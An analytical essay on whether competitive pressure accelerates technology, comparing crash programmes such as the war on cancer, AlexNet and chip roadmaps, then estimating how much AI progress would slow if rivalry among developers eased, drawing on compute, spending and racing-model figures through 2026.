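The United States tried to cure cancer with the kind of crash programme that had produced the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, though no one knew how to cure the disease. In December 1969 campaigners took out newspaper advertisements telling President Nixon that he could cure cancer. They quoted Sidney Farber, a pioneer of chemotherapy, who said the country was "so close to a cure" and lacked only the will, money and planning that had put a man on the Moon. In January 1971 Nixon called for "the same kind of concentrated effort that split the atom", and that December he signed the National Cancer Act.

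Some scientists objected at the time. The biologist Sol Spiegelman compared the plan to trying to land on the Moon without knowing Newton's law of gravity. Cancer is also many diseases that start in different ways and respond to different drugs, so there was no single cure to find.

The National Cancer Institute's budget rose quickly, from $233 million in 1971 to $1 billion in 1980, although high inflation accounted for part of the increase. Many campaigners had hoped for a cure by 1976, the 200th anniversary of the United States. Instead, the death rate from cancer, adjusted for the ageing of the population, rose from about 199 per 100,000 people in 1970 to a peak of 215 in 1991.

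It has since fallen by about a third, and defenders of the programme can point to research it paid for. Doctors now cure most children with leukaemia and most men with testicular cancer, after decades of publicly funded trials. The institute also spent heavily searching for viruses that cause human cancers and found few, but this work helped Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus discover in 1976 that a cancer-causing gene carried by a chicken virus had come from normal cells. Later drugs, such as imatinib for one kind of leukaemia, attack the products of faulty genes like these. Laboratory methods from the virus search also helped scientists identify HIV within three years of the first reports of AIDS.

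It's hard to say how much of this the United States owes to the urgency of 1971. Changes in smoking explain much of the rise and fall in cancer deaths, and cancer research was growing before Nixon took it up. The long-run benefits are a good argument for spending generously on biology over several decades, but they don't show that a deadline helped. The cancer-gene discovery came from following a surprising result, which a strict plan might have discouraged.

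### AlexNet

The advance that set off the modern AI boom had no government deadline and very little money. Its data came from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and colleagues began in 2007. Most researchers at the time were working on better algorithms, and Li had trouble getting grants for a dataset. Her team downloaded pictures from the web and paid tens of thousands of people, through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, to check what each showed. The collection grew to about 14 million images.

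From 2010, ImageNet's organisers ran an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and an error was counted if none was right. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered AlexNet, which had an error rate of 15.3%. The next-best team's error rate was 26.2%.

The Toronto team trained AlexNet for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, graphics chips for video games that had launched at about $500 each. Training a neural network is mostly multiplying big tables of numbers, and a graphics chip can do thousands of multiplications at once. The network had 60 million parameters, too many for one chip's memory, so the team split it between the two. They also randomly switched off half the units in some layers during training, which made the network less likely to memorise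 its examples.

The breakthrough in neural networks led to intense competition between companies, which later contributed to further progress. Hinton and his two students set up a company with no products, and in December 2012 Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind reportedly bid for it in an auction that Hinton stopped at $44 million, with Google the winner. A year later Facebook hired LeCun to run a new AI laboratory, and in January 2014 Google bought DeepMind for reportedly more than $400 million.

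Competition did contribute to the breakthrough. Nvidia had spent years competing with other makers of graphics chips for customers who wanted faster games, and that rivalry gave the Toronto team cheap computing power that nobody had designed for AI. The ImageNet contest was also a competition, though mainly for recognition. Public money mattered too, since Canadian research funders had supported Hinton through years when neural networks were unfashionable. But no government or company thought it had to make the breakthrough first.

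### Rivals with a shared timetable

Graphics chips became powerful partly because competing chipmakers agreed on a schedule. From 1992 the American semiconductor industry published a roadmap that set targets, up to 15 years ahead, for the size of chip features and for each manufacturing step. Companies from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and the last edition of the international roadmap appeared in 2016.

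A chipmaker can't move to smaller features by itself. It needs a more precise machine for printing circuits, a light-sensitive coating that works with that machine, and new inspection tools, all made by different companies. If the coating is two years late, the suppliers that finished on time have wasted money. The roadmap gave them all the same dates and marked in red the targets that nobody yet knew how to reach, so that researchers could see where to work. Chipmakers still kept their product designs secret and competed for customers.

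The companies also tried to beat the schedule. The 1994 edition projected 180-nanometre features for 2001, and the 1997 edition brought the date forward to 1999. Coordination therefore didn't make the companies complacent, at least while manufacturers could expect to lose business if they fell behind the published dates.

American chipmakers had begun to cooperate because of a foreign rival. Roland and Shiman recount that Japanese companies sold memory chips in the United States below cost and nearly wiped out American production. In 1987 a group of American chipmakers formed Sematech, a research consortium partly funded by DARPA. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow later estimated that its members spent about 9% less on research than they otherwise would have, which suggests that they had stopped duplicating one another's work. We can't know whether chips would have improved more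 slowly in the 1990s without the roadmaps, but the record shows that a technology can advance quickly even when rivals share their timetables.

### The cases compared

| Case | Did experts know a route at the start? | Could money buy the inputs? | Pressure | Rival | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | Mostly | Yes, at enormous cost | War | Largely imagined | Bomb in under three years |
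| German bomb project, 1939–45 | Mostly | Partly; short of physicists and heavy water | War, but low priority | Real | No bomb |
| Apollo, 1961–69 | Mostly | Yes | Cold War prestige | Real | Moon landing before the deadline |
| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | Yes | Yes | Mild until 1998, then strong | Real from 1998 | Early draft; complete sequence two years ahead of the first plan |
| Covid-19 vaccines, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Pandemic | Real (other vaccine makers) | First vaccine in 11 months |
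| Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | For the machines, not for the reasoning | Partly | National ambition | Real (American industry) | Speed target met, little use |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–93 | For some components only | Partly | Cold War and fear of Japan | Largely imagined | Main goal missed, useful by-products |
| War on cancer, from 1971 | No | Staff and laboratories, but not the missing knowledge | Public and political | None | No general cure, large gains over decades |
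| AlexNet, 2012 | Mostly | Yes, cheaply | Little | Real (other research teams) | Error rate cut from 26% to 15% |
| Chip roadmaps, 1992–2016 | For the next few years | Yes | Commercial | Real | Steady progress, at times ahead of schedule |

Pressure was strong in successes and failures alike, so it can't explain the difference between them. A better explanation is whether experts already knew broadly how to reach the goal. The bomb, Apollo, the genome and the vaccines all started from science that experts broadly understood, and money could buy most of what was missing. The three programmes that missed their main goals needed discoveries that nobody knew how to make. Drawing only on the Manhattan Project, Martin and Halina similarly argue that a crash programme is much riskier when the principles are unknown or still changing.

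Urgency still mattered when the goal was technically feasible. Germany had much the same physics as the United States but gave its bomb project a low priority. Pressure seems to have more effect when more is already possible, which is why it produced far more in the American bomb project in 1942 than in expert systems.

Of the seven urgent government programmes (leaving out the German one), four succeeded and three failed, and the three failures are exactly the three without a known route to their goal. By a rough calculation, if having a known route made no difference to success, this exact match would occur by chance once in 35 times. But engineers on the Manhattan Project had to invent a new way to detonate plutonium, so one could argue that the route to a bomb was not known either. If that programme is reclassified, the chance that all three failures would be among the programmes without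 a known route rises to 4 in 35.

Even those odds are too favourable, because they are valid only if the cases were chosen at random and judged without knowledge of how they ended. Farber believed in 1969 that the route to a cure was clear, and Kahn thought in 1983 that AI was ready. If either programme had worked, historians would probably now say that the science had been ready. The verdicts also depend on how ambitious each goal was. If Japan's ministry had promised only a fast parallel computer for logic, the Fifth Generation project would count as a success.

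## How much AI progress would slow if rivalry eased

In past programmes, pressure made the most difference when experts knew a way to reach the goal and money could buy what was missing. AI developers know such a way, since larger training runs and better software keep producing better models. Progress would therefore probably slow if the pressure eased. How much it slowed would depend on how far developers cut their spending on compute and how much software progress depends on that compute.

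Rivalry could ease because some developers gave up or merged, or because companies agreed on a common pace, perhaps under a law. A merged company would still want better models, though less urgently, whereas an agreement could stop companies from building models as fast as they would like.

### Where the growth in compute comes from

Going by Epoch AI's cost data, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute.

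The growth in training compute can also be split by physical cause. Among the largest models since 2018, chip speed rose 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips in a training run 1.69-fold, and the length of the run 1.53-fold, according to Epoch AI. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for about 27% of the growth, more chips for 40% and longer runs for a third. More chips and longer runs both cost money, so by this split spending accounts for 73% of the growth, close to the figure from the cost data. The match is partly a coincidence, because faster chips usually cost more too and this split doesn't count that as spending.

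Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a run that started later with better chips and methods would outperform a very long one. Epoch AI expects that when runs stop lengthening, growth in compute could slow after 2027 unless developers add chips faster. Without those extra chips, fivefold growth would fall to about 3.3-fold. That slowdown would not result from weaker rivalry. A developer with fewer rivals might even train for longer, since it would be in less of a hurry to release the result.

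### Capital spending

Most of the money for chips and data centres comes from hyperscalers, the companies that run the world's largest data centres. The figures below are from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

| Year | Capital spending | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
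| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 | $777 billion | +87% |
| 2027 (forecast) | About $1.1 trillion | +42% |
| 2028 (forecast) | About $1.2 trillion | +9% |

These totals include ordinary equipment as well as AI. Spending fell slightly in 2023, the year AI chip sales surged, so the companies probably paid for their first AI chips partly by buying less of other things.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft account for most of the 2026 total. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined plans at $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January, and their third-quarter spending at more than $210 billion. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, so supply limits the build-out at least a little.

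Training budgets have grown about 3.5-fold a year, much faster than capital spending. This is possible partly because the leading developers have taken a growing share of the industry's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry. To keep quadrupling, they would need the industry's capital spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

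### Fear or expected profit

Companies may be spending this much because they fear falling behind, or because they expect to make money. If they are spending for profit, they might keep investing even if rivalry eased, since a monopolist that expected enough profit would invest too.

There is good evidence of demand for AI. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that companies are racing to build capacity, but that even record spending isn't buying enough compute to meet demand. The price of renting an advanced chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, according to Epoch AI. A monopolist with so many customers waiting would still build data centres.

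A monopolist would probably produce less than competing companies do. In the simplest textbook model of companies that choose how much to produce, n equal companies together supply n/(n + 1) of what perfect competition would. Four companies supply 80% and a monopolist 50%, so the monopolist supplies 37.5% less than the four companies. If training compute fell by the same proportion, the monopolist would be about three and a half months behind the present trend.

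The monopolist's compute could still grow as quickly as before from that lower level, and the same would be true after a much larger cut. Zhang and colleagues calculated that at least three quarters of developers' spending on new versions replaces capability that competitors have made obsolete. If a developer without rivals cut its training budget by three quarters, it would fall about ten months behind the trend in compute, but would fall no further if the budget then grew at the old rate. To have a large and lasting effect on the pace of progress, rivalry must affect the growth rate of spending as well as its level.

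Investors could also slow that growth. The Next Web (2026), citing Epoch AI's estimates, reports that hyperscalers' capital spending was growing about 70% a year in 2026 and their cash from operations only 23%. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year. Companies that spend more than they earn have to borrow or sell shares, which they can do only while investors expect a return. However, one of the reports in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* concludes from Anthropic's build-out that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

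The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 tested investors' patience. Alphabet's shares had a record fall after its October results, which took nearly $500 billion off its value, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). Amazon's shares fell about 7% in after-hours trading and Meta's about 10%. Growth had slowed in the older businesses that pay for the data centres. Amazon's advertising revenue, for example, grew 11%, the lowest rate since the company began reporting it separately in 2022. Alphabet still planned to spend up to $205 billion in 2026, and Amazon about $220 billion.

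The companies' spending plans are weak evidence that they were too afraid of one another to stop. They announced the plans along with their results, before their shares fell. A very large data centre takes about two years to build, so they had probably already committed most of the year's money. They also had customers to serve, since revenue from Microsoft's cloud business had just grown by 48%. Their plans for 2028 will be better evidence, because they can still cancel those projects cheaply.

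### A worked slowdown

Suppose effective compute has to grow 1,000-fold to reach some future capability. Under the relationship that Mertens and colleagues measured, that much extra compute would raise a model's score on a hard test from 50% to about 91%. If training compute grows fivefold a year and software improves threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and

years needed = log(1,000) ÷ log(15) ≈ 2.6

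Fivefold annual growth in compute could come from hardware improving 1.4-fold a year, slightly slower than the recent rate, and spending rising 3.6-fold. If rivalry eases and spending rises only 1.9-fold a year, half as fast on a logarithmic scale, compute grows 2.7-fold a year and effective compute about eightfold. The same goal then takes 3.3 years, a delay of about nine months.

This assumes that software keeps improving threefold a year. But software progress would probably slow too, because researchers need compute for experiments and some algorithms save more compute at larger scales. If it slowed in proportion to the growth of compute, software would improve only 1.9-fold a year and reaching the goal would take 4.2 years.

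| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in compute | Years to 1,000-fold if software progress doesn't slow | Years if it slows with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | 5-fold | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.9-fold | 2.7-fold | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| None | 1.4-fold | 4.8 | 12 |

In the last row, developers spend the same amount on training every year. A single developer on a fixed budget, like the one Fogelson and colleagues considered, can use algorithms that richer companies paid to discover. But if every company stopped increasing its budget, there would be fewer new algorithms to share, so the 12-year figure is more relevant than it first appears.

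Faster software progress makes the slowdown smaller. If software improves tenfold a year regardless of compute, reaching the goal takes 1.8 years with spending growing at today's rate and 2.1 years at the lower rate.

Nobody has measured how far spending growth would fall if rivalry eased, so the 1.9-fold rate is only an illustration. It happens to match the growth in hyperscalers' capital spending between 2025 and 2026. If the leading developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, growth in their compute may slow to about this rate even while they compete as hard as ever. Anyone comparing the pace of progress before and after a truce between companies will have to separate the effect of the truce from the effect of this limit on chips.

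### What slower compute would do to long tasks

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes a similar forecast for the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete. From 2019 to 2025, the length of the tasks that agents completed at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months. OpenAI's research and development compute also grew at a roughly constant rate over those years.

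In their model, task length depends on effective compute, and better algorithms come from experiments that themselves need compute. If compute grows at a steady rate, algorithms eventually improve at a rate proportional to it, so

future growth in task length = future growth in compute × (past growth in task length ÷ past growth in compute)

with each growth rate measured on a logarithmic scale. If the growth of compute halves, task length doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. An agent that can manage 39-minute tasks, as OpenAI's o1 could, needs about eight doublings to reach tasks that take a person a month of work. That is just under five years at the old rate and more than nine at the new one.

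Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on two open-weight families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family includes several sizes trained by nearly the same methods, so the differences within it come mostly from compute. On logarithmic scales, task length rose with compute in roughly a straight line, with a similar slope in both families, though the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. The researchers attribute some of this flattening to developers training every size on the same amount of text, and the fit improved when they corrected for that. They don't regard two families as decisive evidence.

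They then applied the formula to OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which compute keeps growing at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Agents would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% reliability seven years later than the old trend implies. The delay is longer for the harder milestone because more of the progress towards it has to happen after the slowdown begins.

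These delays come from one company's spending plans, not from an easing of rivalry, but the calculation works the same way whatever causes the slowdown. Its weakest assumption is that only experiments improve algorithms. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a study of the same trend published earlier in 2025, expected developers to make up for part of the lost compute by investing more in algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues' main model excludes that possibility. If developers kept hiring researchers while compute growth slowed, and those researchers found ideas that needed little compute to test, the delays would be shorter.

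### Eighteen months or 69

The largest published estimate of how much an agreement could slow AI progress comes from a November 2026 model by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, while the same companies take 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint profit.

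Each company divides its compute between research that makes AI more capable, safety research and serving customers. Faster progress brings profits sooner and gives the company a better chance of winning a commercial prize. But it also leaves less time for safety research, which raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every company's profits. A company will therefore accept another month's delay only if the delay makes development sufficiently safer. For a racing company, the danger has to fall each month by at least

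N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of companies and r is the monthly cost of waiting for profits. The prize's share of the industry's final value is π, and κ measures how much a month's lead improves a company's odds of winning it. With three companies and Gan's values (r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5), the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule no company can get ahead, and the companies count all of the danger instead of a third of it each. They then accept any delay that cuts the danger by 0.25% a month.

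The racing companies put 50% of their compute into capability research. The common rule cuts this to 0.06%, roughly one eight-hundredth of the racing level, yet the period becomes only about four times as long. The formula for the arrival time explains why. With Gan's values it is

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

where T is the length of the takeoff period in months and x is the percentage of compute that goes to capability research. If x falls from 50 to 25, the right-hand side is 1 + 1.41 × 1.83, or 3.59, and T is 22.1 months. Halving the research compute adds only about four months.

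One reason is that research speed grows only with the square root of compute, because many experiments overlap or add little, so half the compute still gives 71% of the speed. That alone would lengthen the period to about 25 months. The other reason is that each company's total compute doubles every six months in the model, so a slower company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

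| Situation | Compute used for capability research | Length of the takeoff period |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing companies | 95% | 14.6 months |
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months |
| Three companies, one of which almost stops | 35% at the other two | 20 months |
| Two racing companies | 11% | 27.7 months |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months |
| Three companies, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months |
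| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months |

The 20-month figure comes from putting the other two companies' 35% into the formula. By this estimate, if one company alone gave up nearly all its capability research, it would delay its rivals by only about two months.

### What the model assumes

Gan's model can't prove that competition makes companies go this fast, because it assumes the racing speed. The 18 months comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed the 50% share. Gan then set κ to the value that would make three competing companies choose that share. The 7.5% that the prize contributes to the threshold is therefore the amount needed to match the assumed speed after everything else is counted. If the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ would make the companies choose a 50% share.

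The 69-month figure also depends on how dangerous the technology is assumed to be. Gan's main case assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. At 25%, the common rule sets research at 0.72% of compute, which by the same formula gives a takeoff period of about 48 months. If the companies saw no danger, the common rule would not slow them, since slowing down would only postpone their profits. So the gap between 18 and 69 months mostly measures how much companies that fear catastrophe would slow down if they could trust one another to do the same. It is weak evidence of how hard a company with no rivals and no such fears would work.

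The model may understate the effect of easing rivalry in one respect, because in it the companies' compute doubles every six months regardless of competition. With less competition, they might also buy fewer chips. If compute doubled every 12 months instead, the racing companies would need 22.5 months, by the reasoning behind the formula, or about 29 months if they also halved their research share.

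The model also leaves out foreign competitors. Dan Wang estimates that Chinese developers are six to nine months behind the leading American ones, so they would have ample time to catch up if only American companies extended an 18-month period to 69 months. Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat too, since they learn so much from American models. But an American rule that ignored them would be hard to defend politically after the first year, so Amodei's plan for pacing AI ends with an attempt at global coordination.

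Gan's most surprising result is that companies would slow to the common rule's pace if each published every discovery immediately, because none could then get ahead. But the model assumes that three companies sharing everything advance no faster than one company working alone with the same research share. It leaves out the work rivals save by not repeating one another's experiments, which is the usual reason to expect openness to speed up research. DeepSeek's published methods, for instance, spared Moonshot much of that work.

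### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, hire an independent outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of overseeing the results. The accord is one page long and has no penalties, although President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu.

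The accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, and each company still gains as much as before from getting ahead, so in Gan's model the accord doesn't slow them. The audits might lead companies to do more safety research, which reduces the danger in the model. If every company raised its share of compute for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But because development had become safer, the companies would also race harder, raising capability research from 50% to 75% of compute. By the arrival formula, the takeoff period would shrink from 18 months to about 16.

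That last step is probably exaggerated. In the model, companies get all the extra research compute by diverting it from customers, which costs them nothing, but real companies need the revenue. Real audits might also delay a release if they found a serious problem. Even so, the accord shows that companies can cooperate on safety without easing their rivalry.

It could still lead to something stronger, since its text says that turning these steps into law may make sense. Amodei, who signed it for Anthropic, called it only "a start". In November, he proposed legislation that would go further and include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over building better AI systems. Such a law would be closer to Gan's common rule, because each company would know that its American rivals had to obey it too.

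### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI does more of the research, progress may depend less on what people are willing to spend. Amodei credited AI itself with most of the faster progress since the summer of 2026. He heads a frontier developer and can observe this directly, but he was also arguing for a slowdown, and a claim that progress is speeding up supports that argument.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* similarly predicted in March 2025 that once agents could complete tasks of tens of hours, AI would automate a substantial part of AI research and so shorten the time until agents could complete month-long tasks.

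Cunningham and colleagues examined whether such a process could sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if developers added no more researchers or chips. Better algorithms affect later research in two ways. They change how hard the next discovery is, and they make AI models more capable, which helps with the research. Acceleration sustains itself if

a + b × c > 1

where a is the percentage change in the rate of discovery when algorithms improve by 1%, with the models' capability held fixed. The percentage by which that 1% improvement raises the models' capability is c, and b is the percentage by which a 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery. Suppose a is 0.4, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5. The sum is 0.8, so each round of improvement leads to a proportionally smaller one and growth fades. If b rose to 1.4, because the models had become better researchers, the sum would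 be 1.1 and growth would speed up by itself.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a self-sustaining acceleration would require each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on how much engineers report that AI helps them, they roughly estimated the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. The frontier rises about 14 points a year, so research productivity would grow about 3.3-fold a year, compared with the sevenfold needed. The gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out such an acceleration in the near future.

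Amodei can be right that AI progress is accelerating even if the acceleration isn't yet self-sustaining. When AI makes each researcher more productive and developers also buy more chips every year, the two together can speed up progress well before the productivity gains could do so alone. In that case, less spending would still slow progress.

Compute may also hold back automated research. A company could run a million AI researchers, but they would have to share its chips to test their ideas, and the chips used for running them would be unavailable for experiments or training. Cunningham and colleagues list data as another possible bottleneck, along with human judgement, because AI may handle the programming but remain poor at choosing which ideas to pursue. In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, compute limits progress so tightly that adding researchers of any kind makes no difference.

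Competition also affects how many chips companies devote to automated research. Chips used for research can't serve paying customers, so a company has to decide how much revenue to give up for a better model later. It will give up more if it fears being overtaken. As AI gets better at research, the same chips bring a larger lead, which makes it harder for any company to hold back. The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter were worried about this kind of pressure.

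If the gain per point did pass 15%, a fall in spending would no longer stop the acceleration, because progress would speed up on the chips companies already had. A developer with no rivals might then advance faster than today's competitors do, unless it chose to stop or a law limited the share of its research that AI could do.
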